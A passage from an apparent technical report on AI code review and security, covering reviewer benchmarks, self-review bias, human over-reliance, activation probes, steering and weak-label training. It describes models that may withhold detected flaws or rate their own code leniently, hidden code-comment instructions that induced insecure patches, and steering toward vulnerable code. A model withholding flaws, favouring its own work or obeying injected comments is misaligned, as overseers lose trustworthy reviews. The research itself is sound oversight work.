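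Developers' reactions are an imperfect substitute for labels even when the developers try to be accurate. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it very hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had several times dismissed a comment on their own code, then found after an hour's work that the comment was right.

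Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel, has them verify the candidates to remove false alarms, and ranks the rest by severity. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the system's findings incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change, because the system can't.

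A review by this system takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. At $20 per review, the 10,000 changes in the earlier example would cost $200,000 to review. If the reviewer found 160 of the 200 vulnerable changes, the cost would be $1,250 per vulnerable change found, though the reviews would also find ordinary bugs.

### What known bugs can't measure

The share of comments that lead to a change doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed. To estimate recall, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had confirmed. They had a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, examine the same code changes with different amounts of computation.

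The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and its recall also fell faster on Codex-written code when it had less computation. This is some of the most direct evidence that results on human code may not carry over to AI-written code, but it doesn't identify the cause. The problems in Codex's code may have been harder to find, or the reviewer may have tended to miss the same kinds of problems as Codex. OpenAI still concluded that oversight wasn't weakening much, because the reviewer's comments led to action at similar rates on both kinds of code. But those rates could stay similar even if the reviewer missed more flaws.

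The newer reviewer also earned no credit for reporting a vulnerability that nobody had noticed before, and the researchers couldn't tell from the test whether such a report was right. The test set contained no flaws that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed, so the newer reviewer's recall on known problems is probably higher than its recall on all problems.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, give an idea of how much higher. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 public tasks from 98 open-source projects. Half concern bugs that human reviewers caught before merging. The other half concern bugs people found after merging, which the researchers traced to the pull request that probably introduced them. The reviewing agent sees the repository as it stood at the time and isn't told whether the change contains a bug.

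In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, named 79.6% of the bugs that had been caught in review but only 64.2% of those that the original human reviewers had let through. Its overall recall was 71.9%, so a test made only of bugs caught in review would have overstated it by about 8 points. Finding 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers let through is still good news for automated review. Five months earlier, the best overall recall was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

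The same agents scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from one company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that can't be understood from the changed lines alone. Memorization may also explain some of the drop. The public projects go back to 2015, so the training data could have included the later fixes, but it couldn't have included the private code.

CRBugBench uses confirmed bugs as its answer key instead of human review comments. Human comments include matters of taste, and an AI reviewer that finds a bug the human missed would lose points for it. Using confirmed bugs solves the problem of taste and partly solves the problem of missed bugs. When the researchers checked 40 of their labels by hand, they judged 37 to be real bugs that a reviewer could have detected. But the benchmark measures only recall, not precision, so an agent can make four worthless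 comments and one good one and still get full credit. It also covers bugs of every kind, and the agents did worse on non-functional ones, a category that in software engineering usually includes security.

### Is checking cheaper than writing?

Automated review is worthwhile if a model can find a mistake with less work than it takes to write the program. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it can, because one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change may require searching through many possible designs. In their experiment, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code.

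This argument seems to fit security well, since one request for `../files-private/payroll.csv` is enough to show that the download function is vulnerable. But it applies only to finding flaws, because one well-chosen test can't show that code has none.

Checking can also fail when the writer has searched much harder than the reviewer. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to pick the correct program from pairs of ChatGPT's answers to difficult competition problems. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to get a correct answer to these problems, and a single critique from a model did not significantly help the contractors. A coding agent that keeps revising its program until all the tests pass may create the same imbalance, because only hard-to-notice mistakes will remain.

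*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of review on 116 recent programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer then read it and submitted a final version without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 |
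| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |

When a model reviewed its own program, the review cost about two thirds to three quarters as much as writing the program. Checking alone would cost less, because the reviewer also had to produce a complete program. Still, having Claude write the program without review cost about half as much as having it review GPT-5.5's work, and solved slightly more problems.

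A review can also do harm. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13 that had worked. A reviewer that only writes comments doesn't change the code itself, but an author or coding agent can break working code by following a wrong comment.

Spending more on computation improves detection, but some methods gain far more for their cost than others. Yang and colleagues raised one model's detection rate from 36% to 57% by having it reason longer, at 23 times the cost. Prompts that encouraged agents to explore the repository improved detection by up to 5.8% and added only 10% to the cost. Using several agents cost more than five times as much and improved detection by 4.7%. A team with a limited budget should probably try the exploration prompts first.

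### A model that reviews its own code

Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code. If that model hasn't learned that a sibling folder can defeat a prefix check, it will make the mistake when writing and overlook it when reviewing. Training could also lead the writer to produce code that the reviewer tends to pass. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's results on Codex-written and human-written changes, but they say no clean direct measurement exists.

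A model's review of its own code can be useful. When Blain and Noiseux asked models for a security review, the models recognised 70 of 89 proven flaws in code they had written. In the table above, GPT-5.5 raised its score by 13 points by reviewing its own programs. Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from reviewing its own, because it repaired three programs and broke three others.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds different mistakes, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the originals found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A lightweight model from another company did no better than the original model.

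This is weak evidence about shared blind spots, because Song's records for some of the same-model reviews are incomplete, and the errors were planted, so they may not be the kind the writing model tends to make. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more similar errors. A reviewing model from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

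A separate problem is that a model may detect a flaw in code and still rate the code too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares how models judge the same patches in a new conversation and in the conversation where they wrote them.

The score measures how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. A score of 1 means every passing patch got a higher rating than every failing one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Models scored 0.99 when they rated their own patches in a new conversation. The score fell to 0.92 when the rating was requested in a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The main change was that the models rated failing patches too highly.

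The effect was larger in a security test. The researchers hid instructions in code comments that led models to write patches with flaws such as path traversal, and kept only the patches where the model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed it in the conversation where it had written the patch. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, and neither did letting it reason for longer.

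Starting a new conversation takes little effort and removes most of a model's bias toward its own work. However, Song found a much smaller benefit, too small to distinguish from chance, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task. A new conversation also can't give the model knowledge it lacks. A team can easily miss the bias in testing, because in Khullar and colleagues' experiments it often disappeared when a model judged another model's code. A reviewer could therefore score very well on a standard test set and still judge its own work too leniently.

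### When people trust a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz said OpenAI had already begun to see people do this. OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes. This is encouraging for ordinary bugs, but missed vulnerabilities could take years to show up in that figure.

How much harm this trust does depends on how well people review code without the tool. Suppose that people who read every change find 30 of 100 vulnerabilities. If an automated reviewer finds 80 and people stop reading the changes it passes, the team still catches far more than before. Now suppose that the reviewer finds only 20 of 100 flaws that depend on unwritten rules about who may see which files, while people would find 30. A team that stops reading will catch fewer of those flaws than it did without the tool. A reviewer with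 high average recall can therefore make security worse in the areas where it is weak.

There is good evidence that human review is under pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Among those surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% saying it had made them worse.

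Developers who used AI for review didn't find it easier to keep up with the volume of changes. Forty-seven percent said that since AI began writing code, they had more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this had happened less often. More reported an increase in subtly incorrect code (40%) than a decrease (26%). About half said that authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, which removes one way for reviewers to discover that nobody has thought about an attack.

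The survey can't show that automated review made people careless, because it recorded developers' impressions and AI-written code was increasing the workload at the same time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study that comes closer to measuring the effect. Expert developers who received a model's review found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they didn't save time or become more confident. The model's comments drew their attention to the parts of the code it had flagged.

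Over time, people may also lose the skill they need to check the model's reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) develops this theory from practitioners' writing. Developers learn to spot subtle bugs by reviewing code closely, so automation that makes their reviews shallower also gives them less practice. The paper proposes that AI could instead improve these skills if it assists human reviewers without replacing them. Both hypotheses are based on opinions, but if the second is right, a team has some control over whether its reviewers keep their skills.

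### Judging a reviewer before relying on it

A team can test a reviewer on its own code in a few weeks, using the methods for sampling and planting flaws described earlier.

1. Fix the whole arrangement first, including the model, its instructions, its access to the repository and the number of comments it may make. If it will review code from the same model, test it on that code, in the kind of conversation it will have at work.
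2. Collect vulnerabilities that people found only after merging, and restore the repository to the change that introduced each one. Remove the later history and internet access so that the reviewer can't look up the fix.
3. Report recall separately for human-written and AI-written code, and for each type of weakness that matters. An average could hide a type the reviewer almost never finds.
4. Run the reviewer on the repaired versions too, and give it no credit for a complaint that it makes about both.
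5. Have experts check every comment on a random sample of ordinary changes, with enough time to prove a comment right or wrong. Treat a finding that isn't in the records as unknown until they have checked it.
6. Have experts read a random sample of the changes that the reviewer passed, and use the result to decide which parts of the code still need a human reader.
7. After deployment, occasionally plant a flaw that the reviewer is known to miss in a change awaiting human review, and block that change from release. If people approve it, they have probably stopped reading what the reviewer passes.

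## Comparing a model's stated verdict with its internal activations

When a model reviews code and reports no flaw, it may have detected none, or it may have detected one and not reported it. As the model reads a function, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, and some of these may differ between vulnerable and secure code even when the written verdict doesn't. Researchers have tried to detect flaws from these activations. In small open models they have found a real signal, but it works much better for picking out the vulnerable one of two versions of a function than for judging one function alone.

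### The latent-knowledge problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the people still see a diamond. The system's activations may represent the theft, and the people want the system to report it. But they can train it only on answers they can check, and here they would mark "the diamond is safe" as correct.

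Training on such answers could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the system's activations represent, or a human simulator, which predicts and reports what people would conclude from the camera. Both give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened and differ only when people are fooled, so labels from cases people can judge correctly don't favour either one.

Code can fool people in the same way. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) presents as secure a function by DeepSeek-Coder that unpacks an archive into a folder. The function tries to check that every file will land inside the folder, but it uses Python's `os.path.commonprefix`, which compares paths character by character, so it has the same flaw as the `download` function. If the folder is `/srv/files`, an archive entry named `../files-private/payroll.csv`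 passes the check. Unless the installed version of Python blocks such archives, unpacking this one overwrites `/srv/files-private/payroll.csv`. A reviewing model trained on the paper's label would be rewarded for calling the function secure, whatever its activations represented.

Suppose a model's activations represent the missing slash, but the model still writes "no vulnerability found". The prompt may have been poorly worded, or the model may be unable to put the information into words. Training may also have taught it not to report flaws, for example by giving it more reward when its code passed review.

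These causes call for different remedies. If the questions were bad, clearer instructions or more room to reason should improve the verdict. If the model can't put the information into words, better questions won't help much, but a tool that reads the activations should. Withholding is harder to identify, because a model may withhold a flaw under every prompt, and then it looks the same as a model that can't report the flaw. The activations may also not represent the flaw at all, in which case no questioning will find it.

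### Models that can explain the flaws they write

Models often write a flaw, then name, explain and repair it when asked whether the code is vulnerable, according to *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026). The underlying paper, *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, reports this pattern in five models and six types of vulnerability. Sandoval concludes that training on more secure code targets the wrong problem, because the models have already learned what a vulnerability is but don't apply that knowledge when they write code.

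Blain and Noiseux gave models only vulnerable code to review, but Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, also included secure code. They described a particular weakness to the models, showed four examples, and asked whether each sample had it. CodeLlama 7B recognised 64% of the vulnerable samples and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B recognised 23%, so a test on vulnerable code alone would have favoured CodeLlama. But CodeLlama was right about only 10% of the secure samples, compared with 74% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

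Models that reason in writing before they answer have a chance to apply what they have learned. *SecReason* (2026) studied six such models on 173 programming tasks. The models drafted their programs early in the reasoning, and mentioning security terms didn't reliably keep flaws out of the final code.

Warning the model while it was writing the code worked much better. The SecReason system scans the draft as the model writes it and inserts a warning when a completed statement breaks a security rule. The researchers tested it with two models on tasks where the models had introduced flaws without warnings. The share of runs that ended in secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The researchers had calibrated the rules on their own corpus, so the gains would probably be smaller elsewhere. Because the rules detected the flaws, the experiment shows that the models could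 repair them but doesn't show whether the models had noticed them.

### Why longer fixes look less probable

Another way to study what a model has learned is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the vulnerable and fixed versions of the same code. Melo, Reis and colleagues did this in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* for about 2,500 pairs and six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their headline figure, that the models favour insecure code in about 92% of cases, counts every pair in which at least one of three measures favours the vulnerable version. The three measures disagree sharply.

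| Measure | Pairs in which it favours the secure version |
|---|---|
| Fluency: average probability per token | 73–76% |
| Certainty: how sure the model is of each next token | 72–76% |
| Total probability of the whole passage | 15–16% |
| All three | 8–9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. Two of the three measures favour the secure version about three quarters of the time, so the 92% comes mostly from the third, total probability.

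Total probability penalises length. If a passage has *N* tokens and each costs *h* on average, its log-probability is

log *P* = −*Nh*,

and every extra token lowers it. The fixes were 71 to 136 tokens longer on average, depending on how each model divides text into tokens. In one example from the paper, a token costs about 1.6. At that rate, 71 extra tokens make a passage about 10⁴⁹ times less probable, even if every line of it looks perfectly natural to the model.

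Melo and colleagues' figures show that length matters a great deal, although they argue that it doesn't explain their result. They note that the size of the length difference barely correlates with which version the model favours, but that test can miss an effect in which almost any extra length reverses the order. In about 60% of the pairs, the fix was more fluent and more certain but had the lower total probability. A passage whose tokens are more probable on average can have a lower total probability only if it has more tokens, so the fix must have been longer in those pairs, and its length reversed the order.

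They also argue that a model which always picks the most likely next token will write the version with the higher total probability. This doesn't follow, because such a model compares single tokens, not whole passages. For the `download` function, the choice comes after `startswith("/srv/files`, where the model writes either a slash or a closing quotation mark. Comparing the probabilities at that point would be a much better test of which version the model is more likely to write. The fluency figures don't prove that the model tends to write secure code either, since the average probability per token is often higher in longer passages, where the model sees more context.

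### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to read off one property. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, every token of the input has its own list of 4,096 activations. To get a single list for a whole function, researchers may take the list for the last token, average the lists, or keep the largest value in each position. Call the result **a**. A linear probe multiplies each number in **a** by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability that the code is vulnerable:

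*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(**w** · **a** + *b*)).

The weights **w** and the constant *b* are the only things it learns. Training on vulnerable-fixed pairs goes roughly like this:

1. Run the model on both halves of every pair and store the activations. The model itself doesn't change.
2. Give each vulnerable half the label *y* = 1 and each fixed half *y* = 0.
3. Choose **w** and *b* to make −Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] as small as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.
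4. Repeat this for several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out training data.
5. Test the probe on pairs from projects it hasn't seen.

Because each function appears once with each label, a probe gains nothing by merely recognising file handling.

Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might learn to find vulnerabilities itself, in which case its success would be weak evidence about the model. But even a linear probe can fit chance patterns in a small dataset. Yu and colleagues fit thousands of weights using about 50 to 150 training examples for each weakness type.

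Each of the nine weakness types in SVEN, the hand-filtered set of security fixes, had its own probe. The probes were 69% accurate for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, 79% for the 7-billion version and 82% for the 14-billion version. When asked directly, the same models were 51%, 49% and 40% accurate. The 40% understates the largest model's accuracy, because its answers were often in the wrong format and so counted as wrong. Excluding those answers raises its accuracy to about 55%, still far below the probe's. However, each probe had trained on the same type of weakness it was tested on.

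### Does a probe find what the verdict misses?

Wiryadi (2026) ran a harder test in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*. He trained one probe for each of five open-weight models on SVEN's Python functions, which cover four weakness types, then tested the probes on published Python vulnerabilities of other types. Developers had fixed 147 of these by changing only one function, so each of the 147 gave a clean pair of vulnerable and fixed versions.

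The probes gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 61% to 67% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' written verdicts were much less informative. When asked whether each function was vulnerable, a model gave the same answer for both functions in 72% to 97% of pairs, and it got both right in only 1% to 13%.

A written yes or no doesn't show how probable each answer was. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30% for the vulnerable `download` function and 20% for the repaired one. It will answer "no" both times, even though its probabilities rank the two versions correctly. Wiryadi therefore also read these probabilities from the model's logits, the scores it computes for each possible next token before choosing one. The table shows how often each method ranked the vulnerable version higher. In the chain-of-thought column, the model reasoned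 in writing before answering.

| Model | Probe | Logits, chain of thought | Logits, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 57.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 55.5% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 44.7% | 33.6% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 53.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 56.2% | 50.3% |

The probe's lead over chain-of-thought logits is narrow. It is only 3.4 points for the smaller Qwen model, while each probe's score, with 147 pairs, has a margin of error of about 8 points. The lead is statistically significant for only one of the five models, DeepSeek-Coder, whose chain-of-thought score is worse than guessing.

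Without examples, DeepSeek-Coder ranked only 33.6% of pairs correctly, usually giving the repaired function the higher probability of being vulnerable. This may be because fixes often add security checks, which could make the code resemble examples from discussions of vulnerabilities. Unless many of the pairs were ties, reversing the model's answers would rank about 66% of pairs correctly and beat the probe. A few labelled pairs would be enough to reveal that the answers need reversing.

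The written verdicts were poor partly because of how the question was asked and the answer read, since reading the logits and letting the model reason each recovered some of the missing signal. The model may also be unable to put the rest of the information into words, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the probes learned from SVEN's labels, while the prompts contained at most a few examples. A better comparison would also train the model to answer the question using the same labels.

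Wiryadi's results provide no evidence about whether models are unwilling to report flaws, because the models had no known reason to hide one. His proposed use of probes also couldn't detect such unwillingness in a coding agent. Most popular agents run on closed models whose activations outsiders can't read, so he suggests having an open-weight model review the agent's code and probing that reviewer. The probe then shows what the reviewer represents about the code, which may be quite different from what the agent represented when writing it.

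Sternfeld and colleagues found that small changes to programming prompts, sometimes as small as one letter, could make models write vulnerable code instead of secure code. They then trained probes on the same models' activations at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any code, to predict whether the code would be secure.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as a missing path check, and 0.674 for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak encryption method. This difference makes sense if a model determines early whether to validate input but selects an encryption method only when it reaches that line. The probes predicted either whether the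 code would work or whether it would both work and be secure, so part of the signal may have little to do with security.

### Ranking two versions and judging one

The largest difference between ranking and judging comes from Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*. They studied eight models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters, using three sets of vulnerable-fixed pairs in C. The main set has 1,618 pairs. For each layer they subtracted the average activations of the secure versions from those of the vulnerable ones, which gives a direction **d**. They then counted a new pair as correctly ordered if the vulnerable version lay further along **d**:

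(**a**_vulnerable − **a**_fixed) · **d** > 0.

This held for 87% to 88% of pairs in most layers in the main analysis, and for 83% to 86% on average across the groups of models. But when a probe judged each function alone, its AUROC peaked at 0.648. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't help.

Both results can hold at once. Imagine four functions whose scores depend mostly on what the function does, with a flaw adding one point.

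| Function | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Formats a date | 2 | 1 |
| Resizes an image | 5 | 4 |
| Downloads a file | 8 | 7 |
| Runs a system command | 11 | 10 |

The vulnerable version scores higher than its fixed counterpart in all four pairs. When every vulnerable version is compared with every fixed one, the vulnerable version scores higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.625. No single threshold classifies more than five of the eight functions correctly, because the repaired download function scores 7 and the vulnerable date function scores 2.

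Real scores are less tidy, but the explanation fits. If they follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.648 is consistent with a correct order in 87.5% of pairs when the scores of the two versions in each pair have a correlation of about 0.89. Most of the variation in the score would then come from things the two versions share. Melo and colleagues also found that activations distinguish types of weakness much better than they distinguish vulnerable code from secure code. Among vulnerable samples, the median AUROC for telling one type from another was 0.877.

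A probe with an AUROC of 0.648 is of little use for review. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a probe that catches 80% of vulnerable functions would also flag about 62% of secure ones. If 2% of changes are vulnerable, its precision would be 2.6%, barely better than the 2% expected from reviewing changes at random.

Ranking can't replace judging when a model writes new code such as `download`, because the reviewer has no fixed version to compare it with. Melo and colleagues suggest using the probe on changes to existing code, where the reviewer can compare the versions before and after. That could catch a change like the one in PyMdown, where developers relaxed a working path check. But most changes add features or fix ordinary bugs without affecting security, and the probe's score will still rise or fall. Nobody has shown how often the probe would raise a false alarm on such changes.

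The direction may also respond to features of fixes unrelated to security. Security fixes often involve similar edits, such as adding a condition, so a direction that distinguishes code before an edit from code after it would order many pairs correctly. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but lacked enough comparable pairs of ordinary C edits to test it. It is more plausible because the ordering is as good at layer 3 as at layer 23, and early layers mostly process individual tokens. They also adjusted for code length, but they report adjusted figures only for judging single functions, not for ordering pairs.

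The 87% and 61–67% figures come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that activations represent flaws better in C than in Python. Melo and colleagues computed their direction from one part of a dataset and tested it on another part, with the same weakness types in both. They kept both halves of each pair in the same part, but they don't report doing the same for whole projects. Wiryadi kept projects separate and tested on a different dataset with new weakness types, which is closer to the problem a team will face. In his early trials with weaknesses found mostly in C and C++, the probes did no better than chance.

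Probes can also exceed the AUROC of 0.648. On familiar weakness types in Python, Wiryadi's probes reached 0.77 to 0.85 on single functions. A probe for a few known weaknesses in one language may therefore be worth trying, as long as the team tests it on single functions at a realistic base rate.

### Steering a model towards secure code

If a direction in the activations separates secure from vulnerable code, researchers can push the model along it while it writes. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compute the direction from pairs and add a multiple of it at one layer:

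**v** = average of **a** for secure code − average of **a** for vulnerable code,

**a** ← **a** + *α***v**.

A positive *α* pushes towards secure code and a negative *α* towards vulnerable code. About 50 pairs were enough to give a stable direction, so steering needs few labels. It also adds almost no computation.

Researchers report that activations often line up with the insecure direction at the token where a model introduces a flaw, such as the name of an obsolete hashing method. They take this as a sign that models are often aware of flaws as they write them. But the activations may only distinguish the obsolete method from a modern one, which a model could do without recognising a flaw in the program it is writing.

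Steering gives stronger evidence than probing because it tests whether changing the activations changes the code. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) shows that the two methods can identify different parts of a model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each weakness type, Yan and Yao took the 256 heads from which a probe could best tell secure from vulnerable code. They switched these heads off one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the secure version changed.

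The two rankings were almost unrelated. The head with the most influence on the output ranked between 64th and 249th for the probe. So a probe can read information from a place that has little effect on what the model writes. This makes a probe's accuracy weaker evidence that the model "knew" about the flaw, at least if knowing means that the information could have affected its code.

Yan and Yao then steered the most influential heads by adding one direction for security and another for correctness. They counted code as vulnerable if CodeQL flagged it, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the code was correct.

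| Weakness | Vulnerable, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

Deserialisation turns stored data back into live objects, and an unsafe method can run an attacker's code. The usual fix replaces one dangerous function with a safe one, which is probably why a single direction works so well. Path traversal, the category that includes the `download` function, has no standard fix like that, and steering helped it least in Llama. On its 70 tasks, steering produced two fewer vulnerable programs and eight fewer correct ones. Results were somewhat better on Qwen2.5-Coder, where the vulnerable share fell from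 28.6% to 25.7% and correctness rose.

These figures are close to best-case, because Yan and Yao chose the steering strength and the number of heads on the same tasks they report. When they chose these settings on separate data, steering still beat the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses, using a combined score for security and correctness. CodeQL measured the vulnerable share, so a share of zero means only that CodeQL found no vulnerabilities. It also supplied the labels for the steering direction, so steering may partly have moved the model away from patterns that CodeQL recognises.

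Other studies report gains of very different sizes. Sandoval reports cutting insecure code by up to 74%, using a separate direction for each vulnerability type. Yu and colleagues add a correction only when a probe flags the code so far, and weaken the correction as the program gets longer. This raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's code that CodeQL passed from 76.8% to 85.7%, without lowering the model's score on separate programming problems. For the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions, the best gain was about one point. When they removed the gradual weakening from one version of the method, security improved slightly but the programming score fell by 12 points.

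The studies also disagree about where to intervene. Sandoval traces the failure to the final layer, where the demand for fluent, well-formatted code overrides a security signal present since the early layers. Wendlinger and colleagues found that steering Llama-3.1-8B changed its choices mainly at layers 13 to 15 of 32 and had hardly any effect near the final layer. Both findings may hold for the models and tasks studied, but a team would have to search for the right layer in its own model.

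A team short of labelled examples could steer a model towards writing vulnerable code and use the output to train a reviewer. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar use. Wendlinger and colleagues found it easier to steer a model towards the insecure of two answers than towards the secure one. But when Yu and colleagues tried to make models write less secure code, the share of code that passed CodeQL's checks often barely changed, and sometimes rose. Someone would still have to confirm each flaw, preferably with a working attack.

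### Turning activations into text

A probe can measure only the property its training data was labeled for. A probe trained on SQL injection, for example, can't show that a path check can be bypassed through a sibling folder. Tools that translate activations into ordinary sentences might describe a flaw that nobody thought to label, which would be closer to what Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted.

The probing and steering studies above didn't test such tools, so they don't show how accurate the translations are. A translation could read convincingly and still be wrong, so a team should treat it as a lead to investigate.

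Suppose a tool translates a model's activations on the `download` function as "this check can be bypassed through a folder with a similar name". The team can run the tool again on the fixed version, which has the slash. If the translation is the same, the tool is probably responding to path checks in general. If the translation appears only for the vulnerable version, the team can request `../files-private/payroll.csv` and see whether `download` returns the file.

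## Training a model to report flaws with easy, weak or no labels

Probing a model's activations doesn't change what the model writes in a review. To change that, a team has to train the model, and the obvious way to do so requires labels for the subtle flaws that people miss. Researchers have tried training models with labels for easy cases, labels from a weaker supervisor, or no outside labels. Almost all of their evidence comes from maths problems, general-knowledge questions and chat, not from code security.

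### Easy labels

Easy-to-hard generalisation means training on cases people can label, in the hope that the behaviour carries over to cases they can't. For code review, a team would:

1. Collect flaws that a working attack or a quick expert reading can confirm, along with the repaired versions.
2. Train the model to report the flaw in each vulnerable version and nothing in the repaired one.
3. Test it on subtle flaws, such as vulnerabilities that human reviewers let through and somebody confirmed later.

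The last step is essential because easy labels can't show whether a model reports every flaw it detects or only those its overseer could confirm (the latent-knowledge problem).

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Among the earlier studies listed in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), one found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data, while another found that training on the hardest examples worked best.

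Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from using human opinions of difficulty. They borrowed a formula from educational testing instead, in which a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *β*)).

They fitted this to the published results of thousands of models on six benchmarks of maths, science and reasoning. Then they sorted each benchmark's questions into ten bands of difficulty, trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one band at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring bands and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Across large gaps, some models did worse than before training.

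The difficulty scores were also poorly correlated with human measures of difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one set of maths problems, and most were close to zero or negative. A team that asks its reviewers which flaws are easy may therefore pick a set that isn't easy for the model.

There is some evidence of the same mismatch in code. In *Smart Cuts* (2025), the vulnerable functions that detectors such as CodeBERT had trouble learning from tended to be shorter and simpler than average, with smaller fixes. Some of them may be mislabeled, since one of the datasets was Devign. But the `download` function, with five lines and a one-character fix, fits the description well. A team that ranked flaws by length or complexity would put it in the easy set.

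Transfer may also depend on whether the hard cases look like the easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that, for most training methods, training only on short problems, such as three-step plans, improved performance on longer ones, such as five-step plans. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or negative, though training in two stages helped.

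The same coding mistake can take many forms. The archive function in the previous section makes the same error as `download`, but with `os.path.commonprefix` instead of `startswith`. A model trained on one might not recognise the other, so a team should include several forms of each mistake in its easy set and hold out at least one form for the test.

### Weak labels

Often a team has plenty of labels that are cheap and unreliable, for instance from an older reviewing model. Khalal and colleagues include teacher–student training, in which one model labels code for another, among the ways vulnerability researchers stretch a small set of labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the case where the student is much more capable than the teacher:

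1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a strong model on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

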